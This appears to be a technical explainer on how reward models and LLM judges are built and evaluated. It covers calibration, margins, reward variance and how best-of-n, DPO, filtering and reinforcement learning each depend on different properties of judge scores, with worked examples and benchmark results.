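# How the use of a reward model or judge changes which of its properties matter

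## Reward models, judges and the four uses of their scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. People can compare some thousands of answers, but they cannot read every answer that a model writes during training. Developers can also ask an ordinary language model to grade responses. A language model in this role is called a judge, and since it does the same job as a reward model, "judge" here covers both wherever the difference does not matter. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model whose responses the judge scores. A response's true quality is what the score stands in for, such as the correctness of a solution or the preference of a human reader.

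Developers use the scores from reward models and judges in four main ways: to pick the best of several responses, to label pairs of responses for training, to filter training data, and to reward a policy while it learns. A judge that works well for one use can fail in another.

### What a judge takes in and puts out

Most reward models begin as language models. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard construction, which adds a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a person or another AI system preferred. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

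The formula behind this training comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

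where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses and $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choice, so a wide lead for the wrong response costs more than a narrow one. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, and this turns out to matter a good deal.

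Some reward models output a probability directly. The outcome reward models Lambert describes, for example, learn from single responses marked correct or incorrect and estimate the probability that the final answer is correct.

A prompted judge needs no extra training. The developer writes instructions and reads the verdict from the judge's reply. In a well-known template that Lambert reproduces, the judge receives a user's question and two answers, writes a short explanation and ends with "A", "B" or, for a tie, "C". Other prompts ask for a rating of one response, such as a score from 1 to 10, or a binary verdict of right or wrong. Developers can also fine-tune a judge on examples of grading, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, so the probability it gives "A" is also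 available as an output.

A developer with a pairwise judge often has to convert its verdicts into another kind of output. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) chooses among n responses by shuffling them, comparing the first two, and then comparing each winner with the next response. This takes n−1 comparisons and produces a winner but no scores. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, so *MENLO* (2025), a study of native-like writing in 47 languages, sampled eight responses per prompt, compared them in pairs with a fine-tuned judge, and scored each response by its average over the comparisons. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons, in which the judge compares each response with one reference response and the probability it assigns to the response winning becomes the score. The paper also reports that these probabilities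 often collapse when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, presumably because the reasoning has already determined the verdict.

### The four uses

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses when a user's prompt arrives, the judge scores each one once, and the developer returns the one with the highest score. The responses normally differ because language models pick their words partly at random. The policy's weights don't change, so a mistake by the judge affects only one answer.

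Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses labelled as winner and loser, without a reward model in the training loop. A judge can supply the labels. The builder of the dataset decides which responses to compare, and some or all of them may come from models other than the policy. Lambert notes that most popular datasets of this kind now contain AI-labelled pairs, and that one of them, Tülu 3, mixes the policy's own responses into a larger pool. The judge labels all the pairs before training starts, and the labels then stay fixed. Online variants of DPO instead sample new responses from the current policy and label them during training.

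Filtering means using scores to decide which texts enter a training set. In the version that Lambert calls rejection sampling, the policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each of many prompts, a reward model scores each response once, and the developer then trains the policy to imitate the best. Some developers also include responses from other models. The developer can select the best responses to each prompt or the best overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the top response to every prompt yields scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores overall drops the fifth prompt and takes two responses to the third, at 0.9 and 0.7. The second method makes sense only if a response that scores 0.7 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 0.6 on another.

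In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to prompts from a training set, the judge scores them, and an update, usually by a policy gradient method, makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches or more. Because each batch comes from the current policy, the judge's earlier scores help shape the responses it scores later. If a turn of phrase earns a higher score than it deserves, the policy will tend to use it more, and the judge will repeat the error. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on a benchmark's ready-made responses may mislead when the policy's own responses look different.

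### Order, margin and spread

Developers mostly rate judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the judge orders correctly. Razin and colleagues count a pair as correct when the difference between the judge's scores has the same sign as the difference in true quality. Pairwise accuracy is one measure of within-prompt ranking, which is how well the judge orders different responses to the same prompt. Another is the share of prompts on which the judge gives the best response the highest score.

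Scores on the two measures can differ widely. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, a leading model ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, while the strongest result at finding the best of four responses was about 49%. The gap is mostly due to the best response having to beat three others. If each comparison had an independent 70% chance of being correct, all three would be correct only 34% of the time.

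Neither measure accounts for the margin, which is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one judge scores three responses, from best to worst, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both judges order every pair correctly, so both have perfect pairwise accuracy, but the first judge's margins are forty times as wide.

Reward variance turns this into a single quantity. It measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to give to one prompt. In the notation of Razin and colleagues, with $\pi$ for the policy,

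$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

which is half the average squared margin between two responses drawn independently from the policy. If the policy gives the three responses above equally often, the variance is about 0.107 under the first judge and 0.00007 under the second. Two cautions go with the number. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so judges need a common scale before anyone compares them. And the variance is a property of the judge and the policy together: a policy that nearly always writes the same response will show almost none, whatever the judge.

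A margin of zero is a tie. Coarse outputs produce many ties, since a binary verdict has only two possible values. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), an accuracy benchmark in which a judge must usually pick the one correct response out of four, reports that language models asked for ratings from 1 to 10 tended to give several candidates the same rating. Sometimes a tie is the right result. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a color of the rainbow, so a wide margin between them has no basis in quality. One part of the benchmark tests for this by checking whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

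### Two senses of calibration

Writers on reward models use "calibration" for two different properties, and a judge can have one without the other.

The first concerns probabilities. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) explain it with weather forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, when a judge gives the first response in a pair a 70% chance of being preferred, that response should be preferred in 70% of such pairs. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency.

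A reward model can order answers well and still be poorly calibrated in this sense. Multiplying all its scores by ten keeps every pair in the same order, but a lead that used to mean 73% now means more than 99.99%. Poor calibration can be fairly easy to fix. *WildReward* (2026), which built a family of reward models from real user conversations, fitted a two-parameter curve from margins to probabilities on half of a test set, and the average gap on the other half was below 3%. Thies and colleagues found that better calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate on RewardBench 2, though this relationship was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. They suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in those areas because a small slip can ruin a whole answer.

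In its second sense, calibration means that a score has the same meaning whatever the prompt. Bradley–Terry training does not ensure this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes explicit that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, and that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. In Lambert's example of five prompts, adding 0.3 to all four scores for the fifth prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best response to each prompt, but the five highest scores overall now include two responses to the fifth prompt and none to the first. So a reward model could be perfectly calibrated in the first sense and still be useless for comparing responses across prompts. Some comparability may arise anyway because one network scores all the prompts, but the loss does not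 require it. Outcome reward models are more likely to have comparable scores, since each of their training labels applies to a single response.

*InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on helpfulness data from Anthropic to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The relation between score and rank differed between prompts.

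Two papers differ on what the common meaning of scores should be. *InfAlign* calibrates a score to give a response's rank among the policy's answers to the same prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) aims at a more absolute standard. Labelers may reject every candidate, and the model learns a score on which zero separates acceptable from unacceptable responses to that prompt. The two standards disagree when all of the policy's answers are bad. If the policy produces a hundred failed proofs, the least bad one ranks first under the first standard but scores below zero under the second.

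### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

A judge's benchmark accuracy measures how often it orders responses correctly in a fixed collection. It doesn't measure the margins or the reward variance, reveals little about either kind of calibration, and can't cover the responses that a particular policy will write later. *R-Align* (2026) provides evidence that these omissions matter. It trained one policy with each of two judges that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, using reinforcement learning. The judge's score rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's average result collapsed.

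Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a text-writing judge from the same small language model on the same preference data. The text-writing judge was clearly better at ordering pairs, but most of its advantage disappeared when the two supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the comparison in *R-Align* involves a single pair of judges, so neither shows how often such reversals happen. Still, the two results raise the question of why one number, such as benchmark accuracy, cannot rank judges for all four uses.

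## What each use reads from a set of scores

Changing a judge's scores and checking whether the result changes can show which of the judge's properties matter for a use. If adding 5 to every score makes no difference, the level of the scores is irrelevant to that use, and errors in the level do no harm there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea. It puts two reward functions in the same group if an application, such as computing the best policy, gives the same result for both. It also groups reward functions by the training data that each would generate. A source of data is sufficient for an application if reward functions that the data cannot distinguish always lead to the same result.

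The table below applies the idea to three changes to the scores for one prompt: adding a constant to all of them, multiplying them all by a positive number, and replacing them with any other numbers in the same strict order. The constant, multiplier and new numbers may differ from prompt to prompt. A hard label records only which response in a pair won, while a soft label gives a probability that one response is better.

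| Use | Add a constant | Multiply by a positive number | Keep only the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hard DPO labels | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Filter that keeps the best response to each prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Soft DPO labels | No effect | Changes the labels | Changes the labels |
| Plain policy gradient | No effect | Changes the size of the update | Changes its size and direction |
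| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | No effect | No effect | Changes the update |
| Filter with one threshold for all prompts | Changes what passes | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |

### Where only the order counts

*InfAlign* gives a formula for how best-of-n changes the probability of a response, on the assumption that no two responses tie:

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y \mid x) = n \cdot \pi(y \mid x) \cdot C(x,y)^{\,n-1}$$

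Here $C(x,y)$ is the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower than $y$. With n = 4, a response at the top of the range becomes four times as likely as before, and one in the middle becomes half as likely. *InfAlign* notes that taking the logarithm of every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves $C$ unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a formula for the average true quality of the winner. The function must be strictly increasing because rounding, for example, can turn a narrow win into a tie, which the developer must then break at random.

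Hard labels work the same way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ as

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, usually the one that training starts from, $h(y)$ measures how much likelier the response has become than it was under that reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near it. The judge's score appears nowhere in this formula. The judge decided which response is $y_w$, and its margin has no further influence. The weight of a pair in the update depends on how wrongly the policy's own probabilities order the two responses, so a pair that the judge separated by 0.03 can pull as hard as one that it separated by 3.

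Many developers also choose the pairs by rank, for example by pairing the best response with the worst or with a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves, for idealized versions of both schemes, that a reward function learned from such pairs ranks responses exactly as the original scores did. The learned function would therefore also reproduce the judge's ordering mistakes. But if a developer discards pairs with small margins, the dataset depends on margins again.

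### Where margins and scale count

Soft labels from the Bradley–Terry formula change with the margin: doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the label from 73% to 88%.

A policy gradient update makes each sampled response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. When the baseline is the average reward for the prompt, adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, because the baseline rises by the same amount. RLOO, a policy gradient method, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this gives the same advantages as subtracting the whole group's average, apart from a fixed factor that adjusting the learning rate can offset. Multiplying the rewards by ten, however, makes the update ten times as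 large.

GRPO removes this dependence with one more step. For a group of responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ it uses

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

where the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation from the mean. A shift changes only the mean, and a multiplier cancels between numerator and denominator. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) distinguishes this from dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts, which does not adapt the factor to each prompt. And as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, centering and dividing remove only shifts and multipliers. Squaring the rewards, for instance, would still alter the update.

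The framework of Skalse and colleagues shows which uses a reward model's training can support. Even with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry comparisons do not determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. This matters only for the last row of the table. A source that supplies only rankings leaves much more undetermined and is sufficient only for the first three rows. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an intermediate object inherits that object's invariances. So if a developer reduces scores to hard labels and discards the scores, no calculation on the labels can recover the margins.

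### Four answers and two judges

As a numerical example of these differences, suppose a policy gives one of four answers to a prompt, each with probability one quarter, and two judges score the answers as follows.

| True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Judge A orders all six pairs correctly, but its highest and lowest scores are only 0.03 apart. Judge B orders four pairs correctly. It scores the best answer highest by a wide margin but scores the second-best answer lowest.

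If all four answers are candidates, best-of-4 returns the 0.9 answer under either judge. B's errors matter only when the best answer is not among the candidates. With two different answers chosen at random as candidates, the winner's average quality is 0.70 under A and 0.55 under B. However, A's order would be lost if the scores were coarse. Rounding to one decimal place doesn't change B's scores, but it gives every answer 0.5 under A, so best-of-4 becomes a random choice with an average quality of 0.45.

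For DPO, suppose the developer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The rejected answer has quality 0 under Judge A's scores and 0.6 under Judge B's. Both hard labels are correct, but B's pair trains the policy away from the second-best answer. The Bradley–Terry soft labels are σ(0.03), or about 0.51, for A's pair and σ(0.8), or about 0.69, for B's, so A's pair gets the weaker label even though its gap in quality is larger. If true quality were a Bradley–Terry score, the right probabilities would be 0.71 for A's pair and 0.57 for B's.

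A filter that keeps every answer scoring at least 0.5 is useless with A's scores, because it keeps all four answers. With B's scores, it keeps only the best one. The problem is the match between threshold and judge, since a threshold of 0.525 would also keep only the best answer with A's scores.

### How fast true quality starts to rise

Policy gradient training takes a little more working out. The simplest policy for the example stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer, and obtains the probabilities by exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total (a softmax). For this case Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that each logit moves at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Applying the chain rule gives the rate at which average true quality $q$ changes:

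$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(q(y)-\bar q\big)$$

The bars denote averages under the policy. When all answers are equally likely, the right-hand side is proportional to the covariance of score and quality, which is the average product of their deviations:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,q) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)(q-\bar q)\big]$$

The average quality is 0.45, so the answers deviate from it by 0.45, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.45. Judge A's scores average 0.515 and deviate by 0.015, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.015. Multiplying each answer's quality deviation by its score deviation gives 0.00675, 0.00075, 0.00075 and 0.00675, which average 0.00375. Judge B's scores average 0.375 and deviate by 0.525, −0.275, −0.075 and −0.175, so the products are 0.23625, −0.04125, 0.01125 and 0.07875, which average 0.07125. True quality therefore starts to rise 19 times as fast under B,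 even though B orders the answers less accurately. B's wide margin for the best answer outweighs the negative product from the 0.6 answer. The example fits a theorem by Razin and colleagues that low reward variance slows policy gradient training however accurate the judge is.

A's disadvantage is partly due to the scale of its scores. If they were spread thirty times as widely, their covariance with quality would be 0.1125, well above B's, and raising the learning rate thirtyfold would have the same effect. But one learning rate applies to all prompts, so if A's scores were widely spread on other prompts, this prompt would still contribute almost nothing.

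Scale can also determine where training ends up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that is optimal under it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect on the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Tripling the scores, however, has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength $\beta$ by three. If the starting policy gives the four answers equal probability and $\beta$ = 0.1, the optimal policy has an average true quality of 0.49 under Judge A and 0.90 under Judge B, a gap that more training steps would not close.

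Dividing each judge's covariance by the standard deviation of its scores reverses the order of the two judges. The standard deviations are about 0.0112 for A and 0.311 for B, so the results are about 0.335 and 0.229. Each result equals the correlation between score and quality times the standard deviation of quality. A's correlation is exactly 1, so no judge could do better on this prompt, while B's is 0.68. The division would magnify A's small differences just as much if they were noise, a danger that *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes.

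GRPO still depends on the values of the scores, not only their order. Suppose Judge A's top score rises from 0.53 to 0.90 and the other three don't change. Best-of-4 and the hard labels stay the same. But the normalized advantage of the 0.6 answer falls from +0.45 to −0.52, so GRPO now makes this second-best answer less likely, even though its own score hasn't changed. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect when they had the same grader score fixed groups of responses twice. When one response's score changed, the coefficients of the whole group shifted, because all the responses share one mean and one standard deviation.

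The covariance also depends on the policy. Suppose the policy writes the best answer only 1% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time. The sum in the formula for the rate of change is then about 0.0007 under Judge A and −0.0032 under Judge B. True quality at first falls under Judge B because its large margin applies to an answer that rarely appears, and its errors on the common answers outweigh that margin. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same kind of covariance for the choices of a student model learning to imitate a teacher. When that covariance is negative, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher but lowers the student's expected reward.

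*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a related result for training on filtered answers, where a policy learns to imitate only its successful attempts. If the test for success is a stand-in for the real goal, the true gain depends on the test's spread relative to its average, multiplied by its correlation with the real goal. In the example, each answer counts as 1 if it passes the threshold of 0.5 and 0 if it fails. The gain is the covariance of this number with quality, divided by the share of answers that pass. Under Judge A, every answer passes, so the gain is zero. Under Judge B, the gain is 0.1125 divided by 0.25, or 0.45, which raises the policy's average quality from 0.45 to 0.9.

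### A second prompt with higher scores

Suppose a second prompt also has four equally likely answers, with the same true quality as before, but both judges score each answer 0.3 higher than its counterpart on the first prompt. Bradley–Terry training permits such a shift. The best-of-4 winner stays the same, and so do the pairs and their soft labels, because the margins are unchanged. The average score also rises by 0.3, so every advantage stays the same, with or without division by the standard deviation.

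The filter, however, depends on the scores themselves. Judge B's scores for the second prompt are 1.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so three answers reach the threshold of 0.5. The filter drops the answer with quality 0.6 and keeps those with 0.9, 0.3 and 0, whose average quality of 0.4 is lower than with no filter. If the developer instead uses judge A and keeps the top half of all eight answers, the filter keeps all four answers to the second prompt and none to the first. Their average quality is 0.45, the same as for a random selection, even though A orders the answers to each prompt perfectly.

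A developer can remove the shift by subtracting each prompt's average score, a normalization that Rafailov and colleagues report in earlier work on reward models. Judge A's top half then consists of the two best answers to each prompt, with an average quality of 0.75. But subtracting the average also removes real differences between prompts. If the answers to the second prompt had actually been better by 0.3, there would have been good reason to keep more of them.

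## Best-of-n: ranking the candidates for one prompt

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the candidates for one prompt, and mainly on which comes first. A judge can therefore score easy questions too generously and hard ones too harshly without doing any harm, as long as it is equally generous or harsh to all the candidates for a prompt.

### Why perfect ranking is enough

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Such a model orders every pair of responses correctly and gives equal scores only to equally good responses. The highest-scoring candidate in any pool is therefore at least as good as every other candidate, so no other way of selecting from that pool can do better. Because this is true of every pool the policy might produce, it is also true on average.

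The reward model has to be accurate on the prompts it is used on. Razin and colleagues note that best-of-n applies it to the prompts that arrive after deployment, whereas reinforcement learning applies it to a training set. Real judges make mistakes on both, so a developer needs to know how much harm those mistakes do.

### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures the cost in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best candidate. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

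$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{judge}}] - \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response selected by the judge, by a random draw or by a perfect selector. Recovery is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect selection.

Top-1 accuracy and recovery can diverge. If four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.30, a judge that picks the second-best is wrong by top-1 accuracy but captures 97% of the possible gain. Landesberg gives an example with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. There, the second-best candidate is worse than the average of the four, so picking it gives a negative recovery.

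### A correlation of 0.47 and a recovery of 21%

Landesberg's main experiment uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt has four candidates: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger 405B Llama model. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, rated every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these ratings with reference scores in the dataset.

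| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all responses (global) | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of candidates with tied scores | 66.5% |
| Untied pairs in the right order | 67.6% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Random choice among four candidates would have a top-1 accuracy of 25%, so the judge was only slightly better than chance at finding the best one. Yet according to Landesberg, developers often assume that a judge with a global correlation of about 0.5 is safe to use.

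To explain the difference, Landesberg splits every score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and the rest is variation within prompts. Some prompts get four good answers and others get four poor ones, and the judge and the reference often agree on which prompts these are. That agreement raises the global correlation but doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt.

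The size of the effect follows from the published figures. The global correlation is a weighted sum,

$$r = \sqrt{b_S\, b_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $b_S$ and $b_O$ are the between-prompt shares of variance for the judge and the reference. The weights come to 0.77 and 0.22, so within-prompt agreement contributes 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the total of 0.47. Agreement about prompts supplies the other 0.41. A judge with the same variance shares and the same agreement about prompts could order each prompt's candidates at random and still have a global correlation of 0.41.

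Landesberg also derives the recovery to expect from a given within-prompt correlation $\rho$. If scores and quality are normally distributed within each prompt and there are no ties, a candidate whose score is $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality $\rho s$ standard deviations above average. On average, the highest of n scores is as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest of n qualities. Picking the highest-scoring candidate therefore yields a share $\rho$ of the possible gain, so recovery equals $\rho$. This predicts 27% for the main experiment. Actual recovery was lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and departures from the normal model.

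The prediction is also fairly close for five other judges that Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation in every row. The global correlation always overestimates recovery, by 11 to 23 points. It puts these five judges in the right order, though, so it may still be of some use for choosing among judges that score the same candidates.

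Recalibrating the scores doesn't help best-of-n selection. Landesberg fitted a non-decreasing curve that maps each judge's scores to the reference scores. The global correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. The lack of improvement in recovery is expected, because such a curve cannot reverse the order of two candidates.

Recovery also depends on the candidates. The dataset includes a fifth, deliberately bad response to every prompt, and adding it raised the global correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2% with no change in the judge. Recovery is lower in most uses of best-of-n, because all the candidates come from one policy and are more alike. In a pilot with four samples from Llama 3.3 70B for each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference, the global correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so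 it is weak evidence for the typical size of the gap.

### Ties and coarse scores

The judge in the main experiment used only about 20 different values between 0 and 100, and in 99% of cases more than one candidate had the highest score. The developer was therefore mostly choosing at random among the tied candidates. The reference scores tied on only 16.1% of pairs.

Landesberg tested whether the coarse scale causes the poor selection by forcing the scores into 20 bins. Recovery stayed at 20.7% on the 3,741 prompts in the test, and the share of tied pairs went from 65.1% to 65.2%. Results on three other datasets changed just as little. But this is a weak test, because the scores already took only about 20 values and binning barely changed them. It can't show whether a finer scale would improve selection.

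Two other results suggest that the gain would be limited. When Landesberg calculated the effect of binning at a fixed level of noise, 20 bins lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while five bins lowered it to 40.8%. When the judge scored each response five times on 500 prompts, averaging the scores cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Many of the ties seem to have been between responses whose differences the judge could not reliably detect when scoring them one at a time.

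### What the reference scores are

Landesberg takes the reference scores as given and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality. They appear to come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which uses the same five policies and a sample of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The reference scores in that study come from GPT-5, not from human votes. GPT-5 rated each response once at a temperature of 1.0, which lets its ratings vary from run to run.

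Some of the variation within prompts is therefore noise that no judge could predict, and the "best" candidate is sometimes rated highest only by chance. This inflates the possible gain, which is the denominator of recovery, so the judge's true recovery may be somewhat higher than 21.0%.

There is also some doubt about which model Landesberg used as the judge. In the 2025 study the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. If Landesberg's judge was GPT-5, the main experiment compares GPT-5's ratings with other ratings by GPT-5. The 21.0% recovery would also be hard to reconcile with the 79.8% that GPT-5 reached by the same method in a pilot on 40 of the prompts. GPT-4.1-nano seems a better fit, since its ratings had a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with GPT-5.2's.

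The gap between the two correlations is not specific to these labels. Landesberg also found it on 512 mathematics prompts with answers marked correct or incorrect. The global correlation there was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The gap was smaller, as expected, because 70% of the variance in correctness lies within prompts.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Landesberg also compared separate scoring (pointwise judging) with pairwise judging on 7,000 pairs, each a best-of-2 choice.

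| Method | Tied pairs | Untied pairs in the right order | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied even though the reference ranked one candidate higher. Pairwise judging picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

The 61.2% figure is inflated, however, by 500 of the 7,000 pairs, which are controls that set a normal response against a deliberately bad one. The judge gets almost all of these right, and they weigh heavily in recovery because the gaps in quality are wide. They raise the figures for both methods, so the difference between the rows is more informative than either figure. Even that difference is uncertain if GPT-4.1-nano produced the separate scores. GPT-5 made the comparisons, so part of the improvement would then come from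 using a stronger model, and part from GPT-5 agreeing with its own earlier ratings.

A stricter test reversed the result. Landesberg had the same judge score four candidates separately or compare all six pairs, and then measured best-of-4 recovery. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from scores and 12.3% from comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% from scores and 68.6% from comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). These samples are small, and GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from separate scores was 43.6% rather than 26.2% in the larger test of 500 prompts. Still, the audit doesn't support the idea that pairwise judging is better in general.

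Other evidence is more favorable. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges on choosing among responses from the same model. Each prompt has ten candidates, including the model's greedy response, which it generates by taking the most likely token at every step. The judges either compared all 45 pairs or rated each response from 1 to 5. Pairwise comparison was better on nearly every dataset. The ratings were too lenient, and some judges gave all ten responses the same high score, so the quality of the final choice depended heavily on how ties were broken.

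JETTS measures the gain over the greedy response instead of over random choice, again as a share of the possible gain. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.18, the best conventional reward model 0.11 and random choice −0.19. With most judges, the selected code was worse than the greedy response. On the two mathematics datasets where final answers could be counted, no judge reliably beat taking the most common answer. The judges date from 2024, and current models are much stronger, but the ties between candidates are partly due to the five-point scale.

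### The cost of comparison and the use of tournaments

Zhou and colleagues compared every pair because none of their judges could rank ten responses in a single reading. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since n candidates form n(n−1)/2 pairs. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) uses heapsort, a sorting algorithm for which the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n log n. Best-of-n requires only a winner, which a knockout tournament finds in n−1 matches. A Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs candidates with similar records, takes more matches than a knockout but fewer than comparing every pair.

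| Judge calls per prompt | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Knockout tournament | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| Swiss tournament | 4 | 32 | 192 |
| Every pair | 6 | 120 | 2,016 |

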